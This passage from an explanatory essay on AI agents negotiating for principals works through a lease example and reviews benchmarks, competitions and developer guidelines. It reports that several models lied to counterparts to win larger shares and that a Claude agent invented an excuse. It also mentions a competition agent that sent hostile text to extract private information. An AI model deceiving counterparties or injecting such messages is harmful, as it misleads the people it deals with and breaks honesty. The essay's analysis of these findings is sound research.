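The proposer chose the plan that gave its own group 77. The group that would have dropped to 33 vetoed it, and the proposer's group ended up with 41. A compromise that left everyone better off would have given the proposer's group 57.

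In all 60 games, the group at risk asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but such a plan passed in only 6. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, one passed in 31. That is a large improvement, but choosing one of the four plans at random would have produced one that benefited everyone half the time. The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and a group that stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83.

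The right to refuse protects a counterpart from a bad deal but doesn't produce a good one. For example, a tenant can turn down a lease at $2,300, but refusing doesn't get the workshop onto the agenda. In all 60 of Ali's games, putting the threatened group's own request on the ballot would have let the players vote for a plan that benefited everyone. These results come from one model and small menus of plans, but they suggest that an agent should take the counterpart's proposals seriously even when it cares only about its own side.

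### Models compared with people

The best human baseline comes from PieArena, where 23 pairs of MBA students negotiated a job offer with several issues and achieved an average of 87.4 percent of the maximum joint value. Each language model negotiated the same case against itself 20 times. Zhu and colleagues then repeated the test with software that had the model keep notes on the other side's apparent preferences and plan each round before speaking.

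| Share of the maximum joint value | Model alone | With notes and planning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |
| MBA students | 87.4% | |

Without the extra software, GPT-5 did significantly better than the students, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse. With it, no model did significantly worse than the students. The weaker models improved most, so much of their poorer performance seems to come from failing to track the other side's interests and plan around them.

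Zhu and colleagues also found that, in other cases, GPT-5.2's calculations were always right, while Grok-3's were right only 15.3 percent of the time. Yet Grok-3 came close to the maximum in the job-offer case once it kept notes, which fits the earlier point that rough estimates are often enough to find a trade.

PieArena probably overstates how well language models as a group find joint gains. Zhu and colleagues narrowed 326 models to 13, partly by checking that each could reach a valid deal in this same case.

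Qian and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, compared people and models on the same chip-trading games. They recruited 216 people online, put them in groups of three, and paid them whatever they gained by trading. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a purpose-built statistical program each played with copies of itself. In the version with three colors, people achieved 59 percent of the maximum and GPT-4o achieved 62 percent. Across the three versions, Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45 percent and the statistical program achieved 74 to 80 percent.

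People and GPT-4o had similar totals but traded differently. People usually offered about as many chips as they requested. GPT-4o often offered more than it requested, sometimes at a loss, and the other copies accepted. The statistical program requested more than it offered and was often refused, but it did best overall because it looked for profitable trades and accepted every profitable offer.

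Generous agents can do well together and still represent their principals poorly. If the landlord's agent had GPT-4o's habits and the tenant's agent behaved like the statistical program, the tenant would probably get most of the gain. Qian and colleagues didn't test mixed groups, and both language models they used date from 2024, so newer ones may not concede so quickly.

### Who gets the gain

The largest study of how an agent's manner affects results is a competition that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran in 2025. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Every agent negotiated with every other over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. This produced more than 180,000 negotiations, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

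*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports an early analysis of about 120,000 of the negotiations, in which another model rated how warm and dominant each set of instructions was. In the rental and job cases, warm agents created more joint value and earned more points because they reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth had no significant effect on joint value, and warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents claimed more when they reached a deal, but Walsh reports that aggressive agents were also more likely to end in an impasse.

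So warmth helped agents avoid walking away from a good deal, but there is no clear sign that it helped them find trades. The distinction matters for both loyalty and fairness. In an invented example, two agents for the landlord both find the two lease trades, and the warm one closes more often at a lower rent.

| Landlord's agent | Talks that end in a deal | Rent | Landlord's average gain | Tenant's average gain |
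|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 95% | $2,000 | $2,185 | $1,805 |
| Dominant | 65% | $2,080 | $2,119 | $611 |

The landlord does about equally well with either agent, but the tenant does about three times as well with the warm one. If the dominant agent closed deals more than 67 percent of the time, a landlord who cared only about money would prefer it.

The competition can't prove that warmth caused the higher agreement rate, because people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. A later version of *Advancing AI Negotiations* reports that asking questions was associated with reaching deals, and long conversations with impasses. Before making offers, the overall winner worked through its goals, possible concessions and the other side's priorities. One of the agents that claimed the most value sent its counterparts text designed to make them reveal private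 information, so an agent also needs protection against hostile messages.

Bergemann and colleagues' price negotiations suggest that firm agents don't necessarily reach fewer deals. Of their five models, the one that won the largest share of the surplus also had the highest agreement rate, and it opened far from its limit and then conceded in measured steps. Agents that conceded quickly did worst on both measures when they were buying. This doesn't necessarily contradict the MIT results, because an agent can be friendly while asking for a lot, and Walsh notes that warm agents also had to stand up for their own interests. But when price is the only issue, reaching a deal is the only way to create value, so these negotiations can't show whether firmness makes it harder to find trades between issues.

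The division of the gain also depends on which company built the model. When two copies of the same model negotiated Liang and Xu's contracts, the buyer got an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's best model kept only 27 percent when it sold to the best models from the other companies. A company that used Qwen to sell could therefore get efficient contracts but a small share of the gain. The prompt's instructions about how patient each side should be mattered even more, explaining 90 percent of the variation in shares that the design produced.

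Zhu and colleagues also measured how GPT-5 and business students split the surplus when negotiating with each other. In a negotiation over the price of a property, GPT-5 got 60.3 percent of the surplus. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students got 53.8 percent, which isn't significantly different from an even split.

Many of the models lied while claiming value. Zhu and colleagues used another language model to judge when a model had lied, and checked its judgments against those of human annotators. It judged that Gemini 3 Pro lied in about 40 percent of its negotiations with other models, GPT-5.2 in about 34 percent and Grok-4 in 11 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23 percent in cases with several issues and 50 percent when only the price was open. Zhu and colleagues suggest that claims about costs or rival offers are harder to check when only price is discussed. Models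 that lied more than their opponents got slightly larger shares.

### Teaching a model to trade

Researchers were training programs to negotiate before today's chatbots existed. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues introduced Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide books, hats and balls that each values differently. NegotiationArena, a platform for testing language models in several kinds of bargaining, followed in 2024. According to Bergemann and colleagues, the models tested on it showed little variety in their strategies.

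In more recent work, a model learned logrolling without being taught it. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on six negotiation games, including Deal or No Deal. They had the model hold 400 conversations and used the results to train a second model to predict how well a negotiation would end after a given message. They then trained the negotiator to write messages that the second model rated highly, and repeated the process four times. The negotiator was rewarded only for the final result, and received less if the conversation took longer.

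On new cases, the negotiator's average score rose from 0.52 to 0.70 in Deal or No Deal and from 0.25 to 0.35 in a job interview with five issues. In both games, it learned to concede on issues it valued less in return for gains on issues it valued more. It also learned to reveal its own values less often and to make more use of what the other side disclosed.

The second habit lets a guarded agent keep most of the gain from a trade. The reward counted only the trained agent's own result, so some of the improvement may have come at the other side's expense. A developer who wants an agent to find trades and be open enough for the other side to benefit would have to reward something besides the principal's score.

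Bergemann and colleagues found a trade-off between winning more of the surplus and reaching deals when they trained two small Qwen models to haggle over prices. Training the models to imitate successful examples roughly doubled their share of the surplus, but they reached fewer deals. Rewarding them for results against a stronger model restored the number of deals but lost some of the added surplus. The researchers blame the reward, which didn't distinguish sensible refusals from bad acceptances.

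### What the tests leave out

Hardly any of these negotiations had real consequences. Qian and colleagues paid their human players, but the models had nothing to win or lose, and no contract took effect. Project Deal's agents traded real goods, but its results don't show how much joint value the agents found.

The benchmarks also give each agent a complete statement of what its side wants. A landlord's agent would have to find out how much the landlord worries about scratched floors, and the landlord may not know. An agent could score 98 percent on a benchmark and still negotiate a poor lease because it misunderstood the landlord. Zhu and colleagues list ambiguous preferences among the things PieArena doesn't yet cover.

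There is very little evidence about how people without help fare against a capable model. The MIT competition included 1,550 negotiations between people and agents, but the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. The students who faced GPT-5 had just finished a semester-long negotiation course, and before the job case they were coached on trading across issues. A tenant who rents a flat every few years has had no such preparation, so the students' results probably understate how much a landlord's GPT-5 agent could claim.

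## Instructing an AI agent on what stays in conflict

An agent that finds both lease trades and bargains well could keep nearly all of the $4,200 for the landlord, especially if the tenant has no help. How much it should keep depends on its instructions. If the landlord doesn't say how much to keep, the company that built the agent has in effect decided for the landlord.

### Four rules for setting the rent

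Suppose the agent and the tenant have agreed on both trades, so only the rent is open. Under a take-all rule, the agent gets the highest rent the tenant will accept. Under a no-worse-off rule, it asks for no more than the rent that leaves the tenant as well off as under the plain lease at $2,000. Under a comparable-rent rule, the rent is based on what similar flats rent for. The comparables the two sides found earlier ranged from $1,950 to $2,100, so suppose they agree to use the median rent for flats of this size let nearby in the past six months, which is $2,000. Under an equal-gains rule, the two sides split the surplus evenly.

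| Rule | Monthly rent | Landlord's gain | Tenant's gain | What the landlord gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take all | just under $2,158 | almost $4,200 | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| No worse off | about $2,108 | $3,600 | $600 | $600 |
| Comparable rent | $2,000 | $2,300 | $1,900 | $1,900 |
| Equal gains | about $1,983 | $2,100 | $2,100 | $2,100 |

Even an equal split gives the landlord more than $1,800, the most they could have gained without the trades. A landlord whose old agent would have missed the trades does better with one that finds them and splits the surplus equally. But a landlord whose agent can both create and claim value gives up half the surplus by telling it to split equally.

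If one company sells an agent that splits the gains evenly and another sells an agent that finds the same trades and keeps all the gains, landlords who care only about money will choose the second company. If only one developer builds in fairness, it may lose the customers whose agents most need it. A marketplace could avoid this by applying one rule to everyone who trades there. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly in markets of AI agents, and warn that such markets could otherwise make inequality worse. Auctions suit many agents competing for the same resource better than they suit one landlord and one tenant, but a letting website could require every agent to use the same formula for comparable rents.

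Some of the rules are also easier to manipulate than others. The no-worse-off rule depends on a plain lease that nobody signed. If the landlord's agent assumes that the plain lease would have gone for $2,040, the tenant would have gained only $120 from it, so under the rule the landlord can keep $4,080. The equal-gains rule depends on what the tenant reports. If the tenant says that the workshop is worth $1,000 instead of $1,600 and the agent believes it, the agent will set the rent at about $1,958. The tenant then gains $2,400 and the landlord $1,800, which is no more than the landlord could get from the best plain lease. Lying about the workshop doesn't change a rent based on comparable flats, although each side can still argue for the flats that suit it.

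### Asking the landlord

Not every principal would consent to an agent that takes everything by default, or to one that splits evenly. An agent that stops at $2,000 without asking gives away the landlord's money, a complaint Condlin made about cooperative lawyers. But some people don't want the last dollar. In the interviews before Project Deal, Anthropic recorded one participant who wanted to seem nice because the buyers and sellers were coworkers, and another who wanted Claude to open with lowball offers, so either default would misrepresent one of them.

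A developer can ask landlords instead of guessing, but the question has to state how much money a rule could cost them. Almost any landlord will agree to "a fair deal", but fewer will agree to a rule that could bring them $2,100 a year less than the tenant might have paid, and those who do have made an informed choice. Some landlords may accept the comparable-rent rule and refuse the equal split, though the two are only $200 apart here, because they can see why the market should set the rent but not why the tenant's savings on a workshop should affect it.

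### When generosity pays for itself

A landlord who wants only money might still leave the tenant a decent share so that the tenant stays longer. The landlord gains $4,100 a year at a rent of $2,150 a month, and $2,300 a year at $2,000. If the landlord's alternative is always the same next applicant, the lower rent pays only if the tenant stays about 78 percent longer. A tenant who would stay three years at $2,150 would have to stay more than five at $2,000. Some tenants would, but that is a lot to expect from a lower rent alone.

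The company that supplies the agent has more reason to care about repeat dealing. The same model may negotiate thousands of leases, and tenants' agents will learn how it behaves. But like the clients of cooperative lawyers, the present landlord would get a worse deal for the sake of that reputation.

A tenant who knows the agent will be fair could also be more willing to share information. A tenant who expects the agent to take everything has nothing to gain by mentioning the workshop. The no-worse-off rule is hardly better, since the tenant ends up with $600 whether or not the trades are found. Under an equal-gains rule, finding the trades raises the tenant's gain from $900, half the surplus in the plain lease, to $2,100.

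This helps the landlord less than it might seem. Suppose an agent known for splitting evenly always finds the trades and so gains the landlord $2,100. An agent known for taking everything gains $1,800 when it misses the trades and $4,200 when it finds them. The fair agent then gains more on average only if the other agent finds the trades less than one time in eight. A guarded agent can probably find them more often than that by offering the tenant several packages and seeing which one the tenant prefers.

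So the information argument supports leaving the tenant something from the trades, but not necessarily half. In the earlier example of a costly search, a little more than a sixth of the gain was enough to bring the tenant in. An agent could promise the tenant a quarter of whatever the trades add to the plain lease at $2,000. The landlord would gain $3,000 and the tenant $1,200, at a rent of about $2,058. But the tenant would have to believe the promise, and couldn't check it without knowing what the trades are worth to the landlord.

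### A tenant with a weaker agent

The take-all rule is easier to defend when the tenant has a capable agent too. That agent will press for a rent near $1,808 as firmly as the landlord's agent presses for $2,158, and they will probably settle in between. If the tenant has a weak agent or none, only the tenant's willingness to walk away limits the rent. In the two Project Deal markets that mixed models, sellers with the stronger model averaged $24.18 from buyers with the weaker one and $18.63 from buyers with the stronger one, though the goods in the two groups may have differed.

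A landlord's agent could bargain hard against another capable agent but follow comparable rents with a tenant who has no help. Many people would think well of a human letting agent who did this, but it is a flawed instruction for software because tenants can hide the agents advising them. If capable agents usually settle at $2,050 a month and unaided tenants pay $2,000, hiding the agent saves a tenant $600 a year. Using the comparable-rent rule for everyone removes that incentive, but the landlord then gives up money even to tenants who can look after themselves.

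Developers could instead try to give everyone a good agent. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT competition and is now at Harvard Business School, told the Financial Times that AI could bring expert negotiation to people who could never afford a representative, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*. She added that the gap would widen if the best systems went mainly to people with the most resources.

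### Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how much an agent's attitude matters. In six offices, 201 employees each brought in a book to give away, and Claude talked with each of them for about five minutes about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then represented each person on an open trading floor, where it promoted their book, haggled with other agents and agreed on swaps. The goal was for everyone to get a summer read they would enjoy.

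The participants also ranked ten books themselves, and Anthropic compared their rankings with the ones their agents would have made. The agents put 61 percent of the pairs of books in the right order, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is still a weak basis for acting on someone's behalf.

Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mostly because the agents didn't know enough about the people they represented. The benchmarks don't cover this problem.

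Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to look after their own person while also seeing that everyone got a book they liked. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, citing Anthropic's paper, reports that the ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku, the company's cheapest model, with the more capable Opus made six times as much difference, or about 0.12. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) adds that the cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones. Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, so the finding that the model mattered more than the instructions doesn't rest on a single round of trading.

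The choice of rule still matters. Project Swap's participants were trading books, so a ruthless agent could do little more than hold out for a better one, whereas a landlord's agent can keep asking for another $25 a month. The cooperative agents also had no instruction to stop at a particular share, as an equal-gains agent would. On the lease, an agent told to take everything and an agent told to split evenly would both produce the full surplus if they followed their rules exactly, but the principal's share would differ by half the surplus. Project Swap tested a general attitude, and agents told to be ruthless may not have behaved very differently from the others.

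The result suggests that if a five-minute conversation leaves out much of what the landlord wants, another ten minutes about repairs, floors and future plans would probably help more than an instruction to be tough. The finding about models is convenient for Anthropic, which charges more for Opus than for Haiku. All the participants worked there and all their agents were versions of Claude, so someone else should repeat the test with other models and with people who have money at stake.

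### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both documents cover, to some extent, people the model doesn't represent. Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes the people Claude acts for, called principals, from everyone else Claude meets while working for them. In its example of a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party but shouldn't represent that party's interests. Claude should also be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, but it needn't follow their instructions and can become suspicious if they act in bad faith.

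Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than American law sets for lawyers, since Claude is supposed to avoid deceiving anyone, even on a principal's behalf. A Claude agent could therefore decline to say what the workshop would cost the landlord, but it couldn't claim $1,600 if the true figure was $400. Claude hasn't always met this standard. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a free day with a colleague's dog made up a house move to excuse a late reply. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person writing online. That lie did little harm, but inventing a rival applicant for the flat could cost the tenant hundreds of dollars.

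OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, deals mainly with who may give the model orders. OpenAI, developers and users have different levels of authority, and messages from elsewhere have none by default. If a tenant's agent sent a note telling the landlord's agent to reveal its limit, the landlord's agent should treat the note as information about the tenant's agent and continue negotiating. The original version also set a goal of weighing benefits and harms to people beyond the user, but most of the guidance on honesty concerns users and developers.

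Neither company gives its models a formula for dividing a gain, but Anthropic's wording narrows the choice. Taking nearly all of the gain from a tenant who has no agent is hard to describe as considerate, and insisting on equal gains against the landlord's wishes comes close to representing the tenant. It seems reasonable to read the instruction as asking the agent to be honest, follow a standard the tenant can check, and leave the tenant better off than under the plain lease. However, a landlord's agent that bargained up to $2,108 could also claim to be following it.

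Anthropic seems to be working on this question. In October 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* reported that the company was consulting law firms, citing two unnamed people familiar with its thinking. Anthropic declined to comment. NDTV Profit relays the sources' account that Anthropic wants to understand how lawyers represent clients while respecting fair outcomes, and that it calls what it is looking for "negotiating norms". The Insider reports that the company is considering how insistent agents should be, and Realtid reports that it is considering how suspicious they should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". These are accounts of internal discussions, and Anthropic may adopt none of these ideas.

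Lawyers' norms are a natural guide, but they assume that each side has someone to look after it and that a bar association can punish a liar. Anthropic's researchers have also compared agents with stockbrokers, who in the United States must seek the best available price for a client and pass licensing exams. The comparison works better for the exams than for the duty to seek the best price. A broker usually finds a better share price among many competing traders, and no single seller loses much, but when the landlord's agent gets a higher rent, the extra money comes from the tenant.

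### What a signed mandate should record

One idea in the Financial Times report is that the user would sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. Realtid likens this to a power of attorney. Loupia points to the French law of mandate, which Article 1984 of the Civil Code defines as one person giving another the power to act in their name. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so the document couldn't create a mandate in quite that sense. It could still be good evidence of what the user authorized, which would matter if the landlord later tried to disown a lease the agent had signed.

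A mandate for the lease would have to assure the tenant that the agent has authority, but also give the agent information the tenant must not see. The obvious solution is to write it in two parts.

| What the mandate records | For the lease | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The agent may negotiate and sign a 12-month lease on this flat | Both sides |
| Conduct | The agent makes no false statements and may decline to answer | Both sides |
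| Rule for the rent | Median rent of similar flats let in the past six months | Both sides, if the landlord agrees |
| Limits and values | $1,900 for a plain lease, upkeep worth $1,500, workshop costs $400 | The agent only |
| Referral | The agent asks before accepting any term the landlord hasn't considered | The agent only |

A landlord who shows the tenant the rule for setting the rent makes a promise the agent alone couldn't make credibly. The tenant can then mention the workshop without worrying that the rent will rise to match. A comparable rent is the safest rule to publish because the tenant can check it and gains nothing by lying. Publishing an equal-gains rule encourages the tenant to understate what the workshop is worth, and publishing a no-worse-off rule gives the tenant no reason to mention it. Publishing the comparable rent does bind the landlord to $2,000 even if the tenant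 would have paid $2,100, so the landlord should know this before signing.

A signature alone is weak evidence of consent, because few people read the terms they accept on a website. A landlord who clicks through a page of defaults has barely chosen a rule for the rent, much like a tenant who signs a lease without considering each of its twenty small charges. The form should leave the rule blank, show what each option might cost in dollars, and require the landlord to choose one.

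According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers also suggest testing whether an agent has understood its client. The agent could predict which of two leases the landlord would prefer, then ask. By the agent's figures, a $2,000 lease with both trades is worth $2,300 to the landlord, and a plain $2,050 lease is worth $1,800. If the landlord picks the plain lease, either the agent has overestimated the nuisance of repairs or the landlord has looked only at the rent. The agent should find out which before it talks to the tenant.

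### When the agent should go back to the landlord

Project Deal's agents never consulted anyone once trading began, and Anthropic said it doesn't think people should deploy agents that way in the real world. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, a mistake that a single question before the purchase would have prevented.

Questions use up the landlord's time, so the agent has to judge which are worth asking. Suppose the landlord might be planning to sell the flat next year. A workshop would then cost $3,000 in repairs and lost buyers instead of $400, and both trades at $2,000 would leave the landlord $300 worse off than signing nothing. If the agent thinks there is even a 5 percent chance of this, going ahead without asking costs the landlord $150 on average, far more than the two minutes needed to answer a message are worth. By the same reasoning,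 the agent shouldn't ask the landlord whether the tenant may collect the keys at ten or at eleven.

The agent should ask the landlord whenever the tenant raises an issue that the mandate doesn't cover, because its estimate of what the issue is worth will be least reliable there. It should also ask before letting a rule end the talks. If the tenant refuses $2,000 and won't go above $1,950, an agent that strictly follows the comparable-rent rule gives up a $1,700 gain. The landlord may prefer to hold firm, but should know that figure before deciding. If the agent can carry out part of the landlord's instructions only by deceiving the tenant, it should refuse that part and tell the landlord, who may want to change the instruction or use a different agent.

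Checking in can also reveal information. If the agent accepts $2,050 on the spot but says it has to consult the landlord about $1,950, the tenant learns roughly where the landlord becomes reluctant. The agent can avoid this by consulting at fixed points regardless of the offers, such as after the first full exchange of packages and again before signing.

Suspicion of the other agent needs similar care. The hostile messages in the MIT competition justify some caution, but an agent that disbelieved everything would dismiss the tenant's claim to be handy with repairs and miss the upkeep trade. An agent can refuse every instruction from the other side and still check its claims, for instance by asking the tenant for a reference from a previous landlord.
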